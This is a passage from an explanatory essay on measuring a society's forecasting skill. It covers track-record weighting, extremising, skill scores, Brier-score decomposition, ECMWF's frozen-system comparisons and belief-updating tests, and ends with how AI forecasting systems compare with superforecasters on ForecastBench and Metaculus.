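| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Score for written explanations | 0.55 | 0.16 |
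| Average size of forecast updates (smaller is better) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Length of the explanation | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Past accuracy was the best guide to who would do well over a season. The correlation was 0.70, much higher than the 0.37 to 0.44 between rankings in successive seasons of the same tournament. This is probably partly because Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered. People who answer many questions one year tend to do so the next, which accounts for part of the correlation.

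The researchers also tested whether selecting forecasters would improve a collective forecast. For each question that drew at least thirty forecasts within two weeks, they took the first thirty and kept the ten or twenty from the people with the best records. They did the same with the other predictors. Selecting people by past accuracy or by the average quality of their explanations improved the forecasts most clearly. The gains were more reliable when the researchers averaged the forecasts than when they took the median, which already limits the influence of careless answers.

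Choosing individual forecasts by the quality of their explanations did little to improve the result, even though explanation quality was the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy. The quality scores identified bad explanations well but were much less useful for telling decent ones from excellent ones. Forecasts with the worst explanations had Brier scores about 0.13 worse than the local crowd's. The gap shrank to 0.04 a third of the way up the quality ranking and barely changed above that.

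A survey could still use explanations to screen newcomers, since this doesn't require a track record. Grading the whole data set cost only about $400. GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of some of these old events, but the method worked nearly as well on a separate set of forecasts from after that data ended. Organisers have more reason to be careful about asking people to judge the explanations. In a smaller sample, readers' ratings correlated at 0.40 with forecasters' accuracy, compared with 0.50 for the AI-based scores, and readers strongly favoured longer explanations.

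### Why the results differ

Group size explains much of the apparent conflict. The Good Judgment Project compared 139 superforecasters with 430 ordinary forecasters, so the smaller group was still large enough to average out most individual noise. On Metaculus, five people were compared with a crowd of several hundred, and five are too few to do this. Mannes and colleagues also favoured groups of about five, but they designed their method for pools of 30 to 100 people.

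The track records also differed. The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters from thousands of people after seasons with roughly 100 questions each. Metaculus could only choose among the people who had answered a particular question, so if 50 people had answered, the top 10% would be the five ranked highest among them, however skilled they were. Its reputation score rewarded participation as well as accuracy.

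Stale forecasts probably hurt the small groups on Metaculus too. Metaculus scored each combined forecast over the whole life of the question, sometimes for years. Five people may not update for months, while the whole crowd is more likely to include someone who has followed recent news. Suppose an event's true probability rises from 30% to 60% after an election. An excellent forecaster who correctly said 30% before the election and never updated now adds 0.09 to the expected squared error, while a mediocre newcomer who says 45% adds only 0.0225.

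A yearly survey that collects all its answers in the same two weeks avoids this problem. Its conditions are closer to those of Karvetski and colleagues' test with the first thirty forecasts than to Metaculus's. In that test, selecting forecasters by past accuracy helped.

Extra effort has the opposite effect, making selection seem to explain more of the superforecasters' lead than it did. The project selected people who had done well, gave them a title and skilled colleagues, and got frequent updates from them. A statistical office that only reweights answers it already has won't get those updates. It could invite its best forecasters to spend more time on each question, but then it would be improving the forecasts as well as combining them better.

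### Separating weighting from extremising

Many of the best-performing systems both weight and extremise, and their published results rarely show how much each step contributes. The superforecasters' market gives some idea of what extremising can do by itself. Its prices had a Brier score of 0.173 (on the 0 to 2 scale). Extremising them with *a* = 1.32, the value that worked best in the previous season, reduced this to 0.161 without changing anyone's influence. The best value in hindsight, 1.75, would only have reduced it to 0.158.

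| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams: recent forecasts, weights and extremising | 0.228 | 0.203 | 11% |
| Superforecasters' teams: recent forecasts, weights and extremising | 0.166 | 0.156 | 6% |
| Superforecasters' market: extremising only | 0.173 | 0.161 | 7% |
| Metaculus, 2021 questions: weights and extremising | 0.108 | 0.107 | 1% |
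| Metaculus, all questions: weights and extremising | 0.127 | 0.122 | 4% |

The 7% gain in the market is about as large as the gain from the full algorithm in the superforecasters' teams. Unequal weights may therefore have added very little once everyone in the group was good, although the two cases are not quite comparable because a market price already reflects wealth and recent news. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a similar result for an AI system that makes several independent forecasts of the same event. Minor changes to the simple average produced no meaningful improvement, but rescaling the log-odds to fit past outcomes, which works much like extremising, brought a further gain.

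Weighting and extremising overlap, because both can move a forecast away from 50%. Suppose two well-informed people give an event a probability of 80% and eight others say 50% because they know nothing about it. The simple average is 56%. If the informed pair gets half the total weight, the forecast rises to 65%. To reach 80%, the organisers would have to extremise the simple average with *a* = 5.7, but the weighted forecast with only *a* = 2.2.

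Organisers can separate the effects of weighting and extremising by scoring four versions of the collective forecast on the same questions: a simple average, a weighted average, and each of these extremised. In an invented example, the Brier scores are 0.200 for the simple average, 0.185 with weights, 0.182 with extremising and 0.175 with both. Weighting lowers the score by 0.015 on its own but by only 0.007 after extremising. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a survey that plans to extremise anyway. The weights and the value of *a* have to come from earlier questions.

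### How strongly to weight

Equal weights are the best choice when people have answered fewer than about 20 settled questions, or when their records on one half of the questions do not predict their accuracy on the other half. They also make sense for a small panel whose members seem about equally good. In these cases the possible gain from weighting by track record is small, and giving extra weight to one lucky forecaster could make the average much less accurate.

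Light weighting suits records of roughly 20 to 100 questions. An easy method is to set each weight halfway between the equal weight and the estimated one. In the first example with two forecasters and ten past questions, this reduces the expected error variance to about 0.71, compared with 0.75 for equal weights and 0.725 for the estimated weights. A large survey could instead drop the bottom third of its regular forecasters and average the rest. Newcomers should be kept at a modest weight, because a missing record is not evidence of poor judgement.

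Strong weighting requires a large pool, long records and clear differences in skill that persist from year to year. Even then, relying on 30 to 100 proven people is safer than relying on the top five, particularly if some forecasters may not answer every question. Organisers can let the highest weight be 10 or more times the median as long as nobody has more than a few percent of the total. The same people may need weaker weighting on a new subject, or after an upheaval such as a pandemic, when old records are a weaker guide to who will be right.

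Whatever weights they use, the organisers should also keep calculating the simple average. If the weighted forecast has not beaten it over the last hundred or so new questions, they should move the weights closer to equal.

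## From forecast accuracy to a measure of learning

Even after the organisers have settled on a way of weighting forecasters, the collective forecast's Brier score can improve from one year to the next for several reasons. The forecasters may have learned something, the questions may have been easier, the organisers may have become better at picking out good forecasters, or people may have answered closer to the events. With a few hundred questions a year, the improvement may also be luck.

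### The skill score

A reference forecast is a fixed, simple forecast, such as the historical frequency of an event, that shows how hard a set of questions was. The skill score is the share of the reference forecast's error that the collective forecast removes:

skill score = 1 − (collective forecast's Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score).

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast as accurate as the reference has a score of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative score. In this example, the Brier score improves while the skill score gets worse.

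| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Collective forecast's Brier score | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Reference forecast's Brier score | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Skill score | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The collective forecast's error fell by a quarter, but the error of a formula that cannot learn fell by 35%. The questions had become easier, and people improved on the formula by less than before.

The organisers should write down the rule for the reference before the first survey, because anyone who can change it later can make it look as if people learned by choosing a rule that gives less accurate forecasts. The rule may use only data that were available when people answered. For a question about whether unemployment will rise, the reference could be the share of the past thirty years in which it rose. For a question about a coup, it could be how often coups have happened in similar countries.

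It is also safer to divide the average scores for the whole year than to calculate a skill score for each question and average those. For example, if the reference gives an event a 1% chance, a forecaster says 5% and the event does not happen, both forecasts were good, but the forecaster's skill score on that question is −24.

The skill score compares people's forecasts with a formula's, not with the best possible forecasts. If what the formula couldn't predict in year 2 was mostly chance, 0.08 might be close to the maximum score. Nobody knows that maximum, so a fall in the skill score is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it looks.

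### Inflation became easier and harder to forecast

This has happened with forecasts of US inflation. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, tested several formulas on past data, giving each one only the figures from before the date of the forecast. One formula used past inflation alone. Another added unemployment, based on the Phillips curve, the idea that low unemployment pushes inflation up. The table shows their typical errors for inflation over the next year, and the unemployment formula's skill score with the simpler formula as the reference. This skill score uses squared errors instead of Brier scores.

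| | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, past inflation only | 1.89 points | 0.62 points |
| Typical error, with unemployment | 1.77 points | 0.75 points |
| Skill score of the unemployment formula | 0.12 | −0.48 |

Adding unemployment had begun to make the forecasts worse, even though the typical error of the unemployment formula fell by more than half. An economist who used that formula throughout might have concluded from the smaller errors that the theory was getting better.

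Human forecasters had the same difficulty as formulas. D'Agostino and Whelan found in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* that the US central bank and commercial forecasters both lost much of their advantage over naive forecasts of inflation and output.

A society can lose forecasting skill because it has put its knowledge to use, so a decline in skill does not show that economists had forgotten what they knew. According to Stock and Watson, lasting shifts in inflation became much smaller after the early 1980s, while temporary ones stayed about the same size. They mention better monetary policy as the obvious explanation but do not test it. If that explanation is right, the central bank was using its knowledge to prevent some of the changes that forecasters could otherwise have predicted.

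The choice of reference also matters. If the reference is the average inflation rate over the previous year, the unemployment formula's skill score shows a similar fall, from 0.17 to −0.66. But in *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?*, Lanne and Luoto argue that Stock and Watson used the wrong reference, especially for the earlier period, and that there is little change when the reference is a model in which inflation depends on its future values as well as its past ones. A survey could reduce such disputes by naming two references in advance and publishing both skill scores. If only one score rises, the evidence of learning is weak.

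### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The skill score does not show what kind of improvement has taken place. For that, the organisers can sort the questions into groups according to the probability that the collective forecast gave. If the forecast in one group was *p* and a share *o* of the events happened, the group's average Brier score is

*o*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *o*)*p*² = (*p* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

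The next step is to average this over all the groups, counting each group in proportion to its size. The average of (*p* − *o*)² is the calibration error. The average of *o*(1 − *o*) equals the same expression for all the questions together, minus the variance of *o* between groups. This gives

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Resolution is the variance of *o* between groups. It is high when the forecasts separate events that usually happen from events that rarely do. Uncertainty is *ō*(1 − *ō*), where *ō* is the fraction of events that happened, so it depends only on the questions.

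The table uses the earlier example of 200 possible events, of which 60 happen. A well-informed forecaster can sort them into 50 likely events, of which 45 happen, and 150 unlikely ones, of which 15 happen.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the 50 | Forecast for the 150 | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
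| Well informed | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Well informed but too cautious | 70% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Well informed but backwards | 10% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

Resolution is the part that best reflects knowledge of the world. The cautious forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones as well as the well-informed one can, but is worse at expressing that knowledge as probabilities. Resolution has to be read together with the calibration error, because even someone who gets everything backwards has a resolution of 0.12.

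The split also helps to separate the forecasters' contribution from the organisers'. Extremising makes each combined probability more confident without changing which questions are grouped together, so it can improve calibration but cannot change resolution. If the skill score rises after the organisers adjust their extremising formula and resolution stays the same, nobody has learned anything new about the events.

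If the reference forecast is the overall frequency (30% here), its Brier score equals the uncertainty. The skill score is then resolution minus calibration error, all divided by uncertainty. The well-informed forecaster's skill score is 0.57 and the cautious one's is 0.38. But the organisers learn the overall frequency only after the events, so a real survey would need a reference based on earlier years.

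Small groups of forecasts make resolution look better than it is. Suppose someone who knows nothing spreads 200 answers evenly over ten probabilities, and half of the events happen. The share that happens will differ between the groups by chance, producing an apparent resolution of about 0.011, nearly a tenth of the well-informed forecaster's. Chance also raises the measured calibration error by about as much, so the Brier score is unaffected. With a panel of this size, about five groups would be better.

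### How weather forecasters measure progress

Weather forecasters have a better kind of reference. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) keeps an old version of its forecasting system and runs it on the same days as the current one. The old system receives new observations, but its methods stay the same. If both systems do better than last year, the weather was probably easier to predict. If only the current one does, the changes to its methods are probably helping.

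From the end of 2009 until early 2013, ECMWF's main score for its northern hemisphere forecasts did not rise, although tests of each upgrade had shown gains. The score measures how closely departures from normal conditions, forecast six days ahead, match the actual ones. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, 2013) compared it with the results of a system that ECMWF had used in early 2007. The old system's scores were unusually high from mid-2009 to mid-2011 and then fell. So the apparent pause had begun in an unusually predictable period, and ECMWF's current system had kept its score steady while the weather became harder to forecast.

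Over the whole period from 2001, the current system's score rose by about 7.5% per decade, while the old system's score rose by about 1.5%, most likely because of better observations. Most of the progress therefore seems to have come from better methods.

Thorpe also found that the pause depended on the choice of score. The typical forecast error kept shrinking for most of those three years. The main score compares these errors with how far the weather departs from normal, so it can rise when the weather becomes more extreme, even if the errors stay the same size. A skill score can likewise rise without any improvement in the forecasts if a turbulent year makes the reference forecast worse.

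Later evaluations contain more cases where the raw result was misleading. ECMWF's *Forecast performance in 2020* covers tropical cyclones, and *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) covers rain and more recent cyclones.

| Forecast | Change in the current system's results | Comparison with the old system | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone strength, 2020 | Error at a record low | Its error fell too | An easier year |
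| Cyclone position, 2020 | Error rose | Its error rose by a similar amount | A harder year |
| Rain, from 2022 | Skill fell for a time | Its skill fell too | Harder years |
| Cyclone position three days ahead, latest season | Error at a record low, just under 150 km | The gap had been roughly constant for a few years | An easier season, along with upgrades from earlier years |

The comparison can also confirm progress. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, skill improved more in 2025 than in any year for over a decade, and its chart shows this improvement relative to the old system. In 2025, ECMWF also began issuing forecasts from a machine-learning system, whose errors are 5% to 15% smaller than the physics-based system's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead.

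An old forecasting system eventually becomes a poor reference because it responds to changes in the weather differently than the current one does. Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach, in *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring*, tested this with forecasts of temperature five days ahead. The 2007 system accounted for 80% of the day-to-day variation in the current system's errors, and a replacement based on the 2016 system accounted for 88%. A survey that replaces its reference forecast should use both versions for a few years, so that the switch is not mistaken for a gain or loss of knowledge.

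A survey of people cannot copy this method completely, because by the time the forecasters of 2027 are asked about the events of 2032, they will have five more years of news and experience. But the organisers can keep a statistical formula unchanged and run it on new data, as ECMWF does with its old system. They can also apply the old weights to new answers.

### Rescoring with the old weights

A collective forecast can improve because the forecasters know more or because the organisers have learned which forecasters to trust. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a similar problem separating the causes of its progress. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, list better models, better methods of feeding observations into them, and more observations.

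The fixed-weights comparison separates the two causes in a survey. Suppose the skill score rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The organisers recombine the year 2 answers using the weights from year 1.

| Answers | Weights | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Year 1 | 0.20 |
| Year 2 | Year 1 | 0.24 |
| Year 2 | Year 2 | 0.30 |

Only the answers differ between the first two rows, so 0.04 of the gain comes from better-informed forecasters. Another 0.06 comes from identifying good forecasters better, since the last two rows differ only in their weights. Both gains are useful to a government that wants accurate forecasts, but only the 0.04 suggests that people know more about the world.

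This interpretation requires a stable panel. New members have no year 1 weight, and if the less accurate members leave, the average improves although nobody has learned anything. Suppose half of the panel has an average Brier score of 0.18 and the other half 0.22. If half of the weaker group leaves, the panel's average improves from 0.20 to 0.193. The organisers should therefore include only people who answered in both years. The questions must also be similarly difficult after allowing for the reference, and the method of combining answers, including any extremising, must stay the same.

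Even with a stable panel, learning can look like better identification in the comparison. Suppose Vera and Wim estimate the same quantity, without bias and with independent errors. In year 1, Vera has an error variance of 1 and Wim has 4, so the ideal weights are 0.8 for Vera and 0.2 for Wim. Wim then studies, and his error variance falls to 0.25, which changes the ideal weights to 0.2 for Vera and 0.8 for Wim.

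| | Vera's weight | Wim's weight | Error variance of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Year 2, old weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Year 2, new weights | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The comparison attributes only a quarter of the improvement (0.15 out of 0.60) to better-informed forecasters, yet all of it is due to what Wim learned, because the old weights would still have been ideal if he had learned nothing. Using the old weights mostly measures learning by people who already had influence. Organisers can guard against this by also publishing the average of the individual scores. In this example, the average error variance falls from 2.5 to 0.625, a clear sign that somebody has learned a lot.

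Returning members may also improve because they have practised forecasting, for instance by learning to avoid careless answers of 0% or 100%. To check, the organisers could recruit a few hundred new people each year and compare their first answers with the first answers of earlier recruits. If each year's recruits do better than the previous year's, practice in the survey can't be the reason.

### Learning is different from hearing the news

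People usually forecast an election better a week before the vote than a year before it because they have heard more news, even if they haven't become better at forecasting elections. A survey's mix of forecast horizons therefore has to stay the same from year to year. The skill scores in this table are invented.

| | 12 months ahead | 3 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
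| Year 5 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The scores rise from left to right because of news and from top to bottom because of learning. If the organisers had asked for forecasts 12 months ahead in year 1 and 3 months ahead in year 5, the skill score would have risen from 0.10 to 0.33, and about two-thirds of that increase would have been due to news.

ECMWF expresses this as how far ahead its forecasts stay above a fixed standard. For example, Haiden and colleagues track how many days ahead forecasts can be made before their match with actual conditions drops below 80%. A survey could report its results the same way. In the table, people in year 5 forecast a year ahead as well as people in year 1 did about seven months ahead, assuming skill changes steadily between the two dates. A gain of about five months is easier to explain to the public than a change of 0.08 in a skill score.

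### Testing how people respond to news

Another way to study learning is to test whether people become better at judging how much each piece of news matters. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a test that does not require knowing the right response to each event.

The test measures how much a forecaster's probability moves by adding up the squared changes. It measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, who starts with an accurate probability and revises it correctly, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

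1. If a forecast changes from *p* to *r*, the movement is (*r* − *p*)² and the reduction in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) − *r*(1 − *r*).
2. Subtracting the reduction from the movement leaves (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *r*).
3. A rational forecaster's next probability is on average the same as the current one. Someone who expected to say 80% tomorrow should already be saying 80% today. So the average of *p* − *r* is zero, and the difference in step 2 is zero on average too.

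For example, someone about to see two coin tosses gives two heads a 25% chance, so the starting uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

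Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for an event are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and finally 1, when the event happens. The movement is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.39, while uncertainty fell by only 0.25. The forecaster may still be rational, because a rational person's movement is often above the average on one question and below it on another. Someone who goes from 0.5 to 1 in five equal steps, for example, has a movement of only 0.05.

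A single path can be suspicious if it moves too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of moving by more than about 2.07 in total. Going from 50% to 80% and then switching between 80% and 20% six times exceeds that. No single path can be suspicious for moving too little, since a rational forecaster may get many tiny hints that all point the same way.

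An average excess across many paths is evidence that people change their minds too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, using data from research by Mellers, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, and colleagues. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Excess movement seems to be a habit, since people with a large excess in the first half of the year tended to have one in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who forecast most often. Random slips in reporting could also produce an excess, but they would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

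Overreaction to news is the simplest explanation for excess movement, but base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to what one already knew, also causes it. The average may also hide opposite mistakes. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. For example, a forecaster might overreact to every opinion poll and then underreact when a candidate withdraws.

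Betting prices came much closer to the rational standard. On Betfair, a British betting exchange, prices for nearly 300,000 sports events moved 4.6% more than uncertainty fell, and only 1.2% more once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Combining many people's opinions may therefore cancel some of their overreaction, though sport and geopolitics are too different for a direct comparison.

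A yearly survey could use the test by asking some participants to update their answers every month. If the excess fell from 20% to 10% over several years, people would probably have become better at interpreting news. But the test can't replace the skill score, because ignorant people can pass it. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and waits for the result has no excess movement, even though they don't know how the coin will land.

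The test also needs a lot of data. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of people who gave each piece of evidence somewhat too much weight, the test detected this error 10% of the time with 10 paths, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. Organisers could use it on a whole panel, but would rarely have enough data to use it on one person.

### Recording beliefs before the answer

When a study's results come out, many readers feel they knew the answer all along. The Social Science Prediction Platform prevents this by collecting forecasts of the effects of social programmes before they are tested. It lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. Its record on accuracy is a reason to favour forecasters' track records over their credentials.

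Such records show how much there was to learn from each study. Suppose researchers expect a tutoring scheme to raise school attendance by 2 percentage points, and it raises it by 7. The 5-point gap shows that the result was news to them. To see whether they learned from it, the organisers could ask the same researchers to predict the effect of a similar scheme in another city. If they now predict 6 points and the effect there is 5, their error has fallen from 5 points to 1. If they still predict 2, they either missed the first study or did not believe it would apply elsewhere.

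Some questions never get a definitive answer, such as whether Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than the continent's did. In a small online experiment, forecasters predicted what an experienced researcher would conclude about ten claims from a history book. The researcher first spent three minutes on each claim and estimated how likely it was to be true. The forecasters then made their predictions without knowing which claims the researcher would investigate. Finally, the researcher spent six hours investigating eight of the claims, chosen at random.

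The organisers valued the forecasters' answers by how much of the researcher's initial uncertainty they removed. A simplified version measures error as the squared gap from the researcher's final estimate. If the first estimate is 50%, the forecasters say 80% and the researcher ends up at 90%, the error falls from 0.16 to 0.01. The forecasters have removed 94% of the error without doing the researcher's work.

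Nineteen people interested in forecasting did well by this measure, providing about 72% as much value per unit of cost as the researcher did. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. A group of paid online workers provided negative value, because their answers were further from the researcher's conclusions than the three-minute estimates had been.

Eight claims are far too few for firm conclusions. The researcher had also read the forecasters' evidence, though not their opinions, before reaching a verdict, which could have brought the verdicts closer to the forecasts. More fundamentally, the forecasters were predicting one person's judgement. If a survey used this method every year, its participants might improve simply by getting to know the judge better. The method could extend a measure of learning to history and other subjects without dated outcomes,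 but the results should stay separate from those for events that anyone can check.

### How many questions a real trend needs

Outcomes are partly luck, so every skill score needs an error bar. A simplified case gives an idea of its size. Suppose the reference forecast is 50% on every question, and the collective forecast is well calibrated and always the same distance from 50%. A skill score of 0.20 then corresponds to forecasts of 72% or 28%. With *n* independent questions and a true skill score of *S*, the standard error is

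2√(*S*(1 − *S*)/*n*).

With 200 questions and a skill score of 0.20, the standard error is about 0.057, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.11. The margin for the difference between two years is larger, because both scores are uncertain. If the skill score rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the increase is 0.10 ± 0.17, so the organisers could not rule out that skill had fallen.

The next table shows how many questions each of two surveys needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 95% confidence level.

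| Skill score in the first survey | Skill score in the second survey | Questions needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 4,400 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 1,200 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 310 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 140 |

Recruiting more forecasters will not reduce these numbers, because the scores of a thousand people who answer the same 200 questions all depend on the same 200 outcomes. Related questions make the problem worse. If the 200 questions come in groups of five and luck is correlated at 0.2 within each group, they provide only as much information as 111 independent questions.

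The fixed-weights comparison measures the gain from better identification more precisely than the gain from better-informed forecasters. The forecasts with old and new weights are scored on the same outcomes in year 2, so much of the luck cancels out. In the example above, the 0.06 from better identification would have a margin of about ±0.06 with 200 questions, assuming that the two forecasts typically differ by about 12 percentage points. The 0.04 from better-informed forecasters, which matters most for a measure of learning, has a margin of about ±0.16 because it compares different years.

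Real forecasts vary in confidence and real references are rarely 50%, so organisers should calculate error bars from their own results. A common method is to draw 200 questions at random from the year's 200, allowing repeats, calculate the skill score for that sample, and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores gives the error bar. Related questions have to be drawn together, or the error bar will be too narrow.

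Collecting data for more years helps more than any of this. With 200 questions in each yearly survey, a five-year period contains 1,000 questions, and the margin for the difference between two such periods is about ±0.075. A rise from 0.20 to 0.30 would probably be detectable. If skill rises by only 0.01 a year, the organisers will need about sixteen yearly surveys for an 80% chance of detecting the trend. Until then, they should publish each year's score with its error bar, without claiming that the country has learned or forgotten anything.

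## Whose learning the figure describes, and what it leaves out

A country's skill score could rise every year while most of its people learned nothing. Suppose track-record weighting gives 50 members of a 1,000-person panel nearly all the influence. If those 50 get better at predicting epidemics and recessions over a decade, the weighted forecast improves almost as much as it would if all 1,000 had improved. It seems odd to call this collective learning when the other 950 members took no part in it.

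### What it takes for a society to know something

One reply is that societies know many things that most of their members do not. Few people could explain how a computer chip works, yet nobody would say that humanity has no idea. The philosopher Alexander Bird goes further, according to *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?*, and holds that a group can know something even if no member knows it. His main example is the community of semiconductor physicists. On this view, a few well-informed forecasters are enough if the people who need their information can find and consult them.

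Others object that knowledge should guide action. If engineers correctly predict that a dike will fail but their report sits unread in a ministry's archive, the town floods just as it would have if nobody had known. Povich (2018), in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, defends Bird against a version of this objection by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, arguing that its principle is ambiguous and is either false or no threat to Bird's account. This may settle the philosophical dispute, but the practical problem of unused knowledge remains.

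*The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (Miller, 2024) distinguishes two senses in which a community can have knowledge. In one, the knowledge is a shared store that many people add to and draw on, much as they share a language. In the other, it belongs to a body that can make decisions, such as a committee or a government agency. Miller argues that only the second kind can justify an agent's actions.

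The weighted forecast measures something close to the shared store of knowledge. The survey also makes that knowledge easier to use, because before the survey existed nobody could tell which 50 of the 1,000 people to ask. The organisers could check whether officials use this knowledge by scoring the government's own published forecasts on the same questions. If the finance ministry's growth forecasts stay less accurate than the panel's year after year, the government is ignoring knowledge that the country has.

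### Two scores and the gap between them

The organisers could also publish skill scores for both the weighted forecast and the simple average. A wide gap between the two would suggest that a few people know much more than the rest. If the gap shrank over time, that would suggest their knowledge was spreading. Here are some invented results.

| | Simple average | Weighted forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
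| Year 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Year 10, if only the best forecasters learn | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Year 10, if their knowledge spreads | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Year 10, if the best forecasters lose their edge | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The gap is the same in the last two rows, although one describes a success and the other a failure, so the gap means little without the two scores used to calculate it.

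Even both scores together can mislead. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and everyone in the public says 30%. Over ten years the public splits, with half now saying 10% and half saying 90%. The simple average moves from 30% to 50%, so the gap closes. But each person's forecast used to be 20 points from the true probability and is now 40 points from it. The average of the individual scores would show this by getting worse.

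Real data show another way the reading can fail. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a public forecasting test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The test takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and generates the rest from databases with a template, for instance whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. For a human comparison in 2024, 500 members of the public answered 20 questions each in an hour. A separate group of 39 superforecasters had nine days, and for roughly the second half they could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The table shows the Brier scores of each group's median forecast, on the 0 to 1 scale.

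| | Database questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Gap | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

The gap on market questions is less than half as wide. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the questions for humans came with the current market price, which is itself a good collective forecast. Anybody who repeated it would have done well without knowing anything about the subject. ForecastBench also scored forecasts on unsettled market questions by their distance from the market's later price, which made copying even safer. The narrower gap therefore may not mean that knowledge of current affairs has spread further than knowledge of statistics.

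People who find a good forecast and trust it benefit from what others know, but that is different from knowing the subject themselves. A survey meant to measure the spread of knowledge should hide existing forecasts from the panel, or show them to a random half and compare the two halves.

### Whether AI forecasters belong in the panel

ForecastBench exists mainly to test AI systems. Every two weeks it releases new questions about events that have not happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in its training data. In 2024 the best model, which had seen the market prices, scored 0.122, about the same as the public. The best model that had not seen them scored 0.136.

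AI systems have improved quickly since then. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

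Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had last answered in July 2024, so the study was comparing current AI with an old human result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also complained that AI systems might be copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues had found that one model, GPT-4.5, mostly did.

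Dominus calculated how well a forecaster would score by copying the market price shown with each question. On ForecastBench's newer scale, 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for always answering 50%. By August 2026, copying would have scored 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Both therefore seem to have improved on the price. But Dominus tested 527 entries and, after allowing for that many tests, could not show that any was better than the price.

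Metaculus provides a more current comparison, because its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score relative to the professionals'. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
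| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. So the best AI systems now forecast short-term questions about as well as the best people, and much better than the public.

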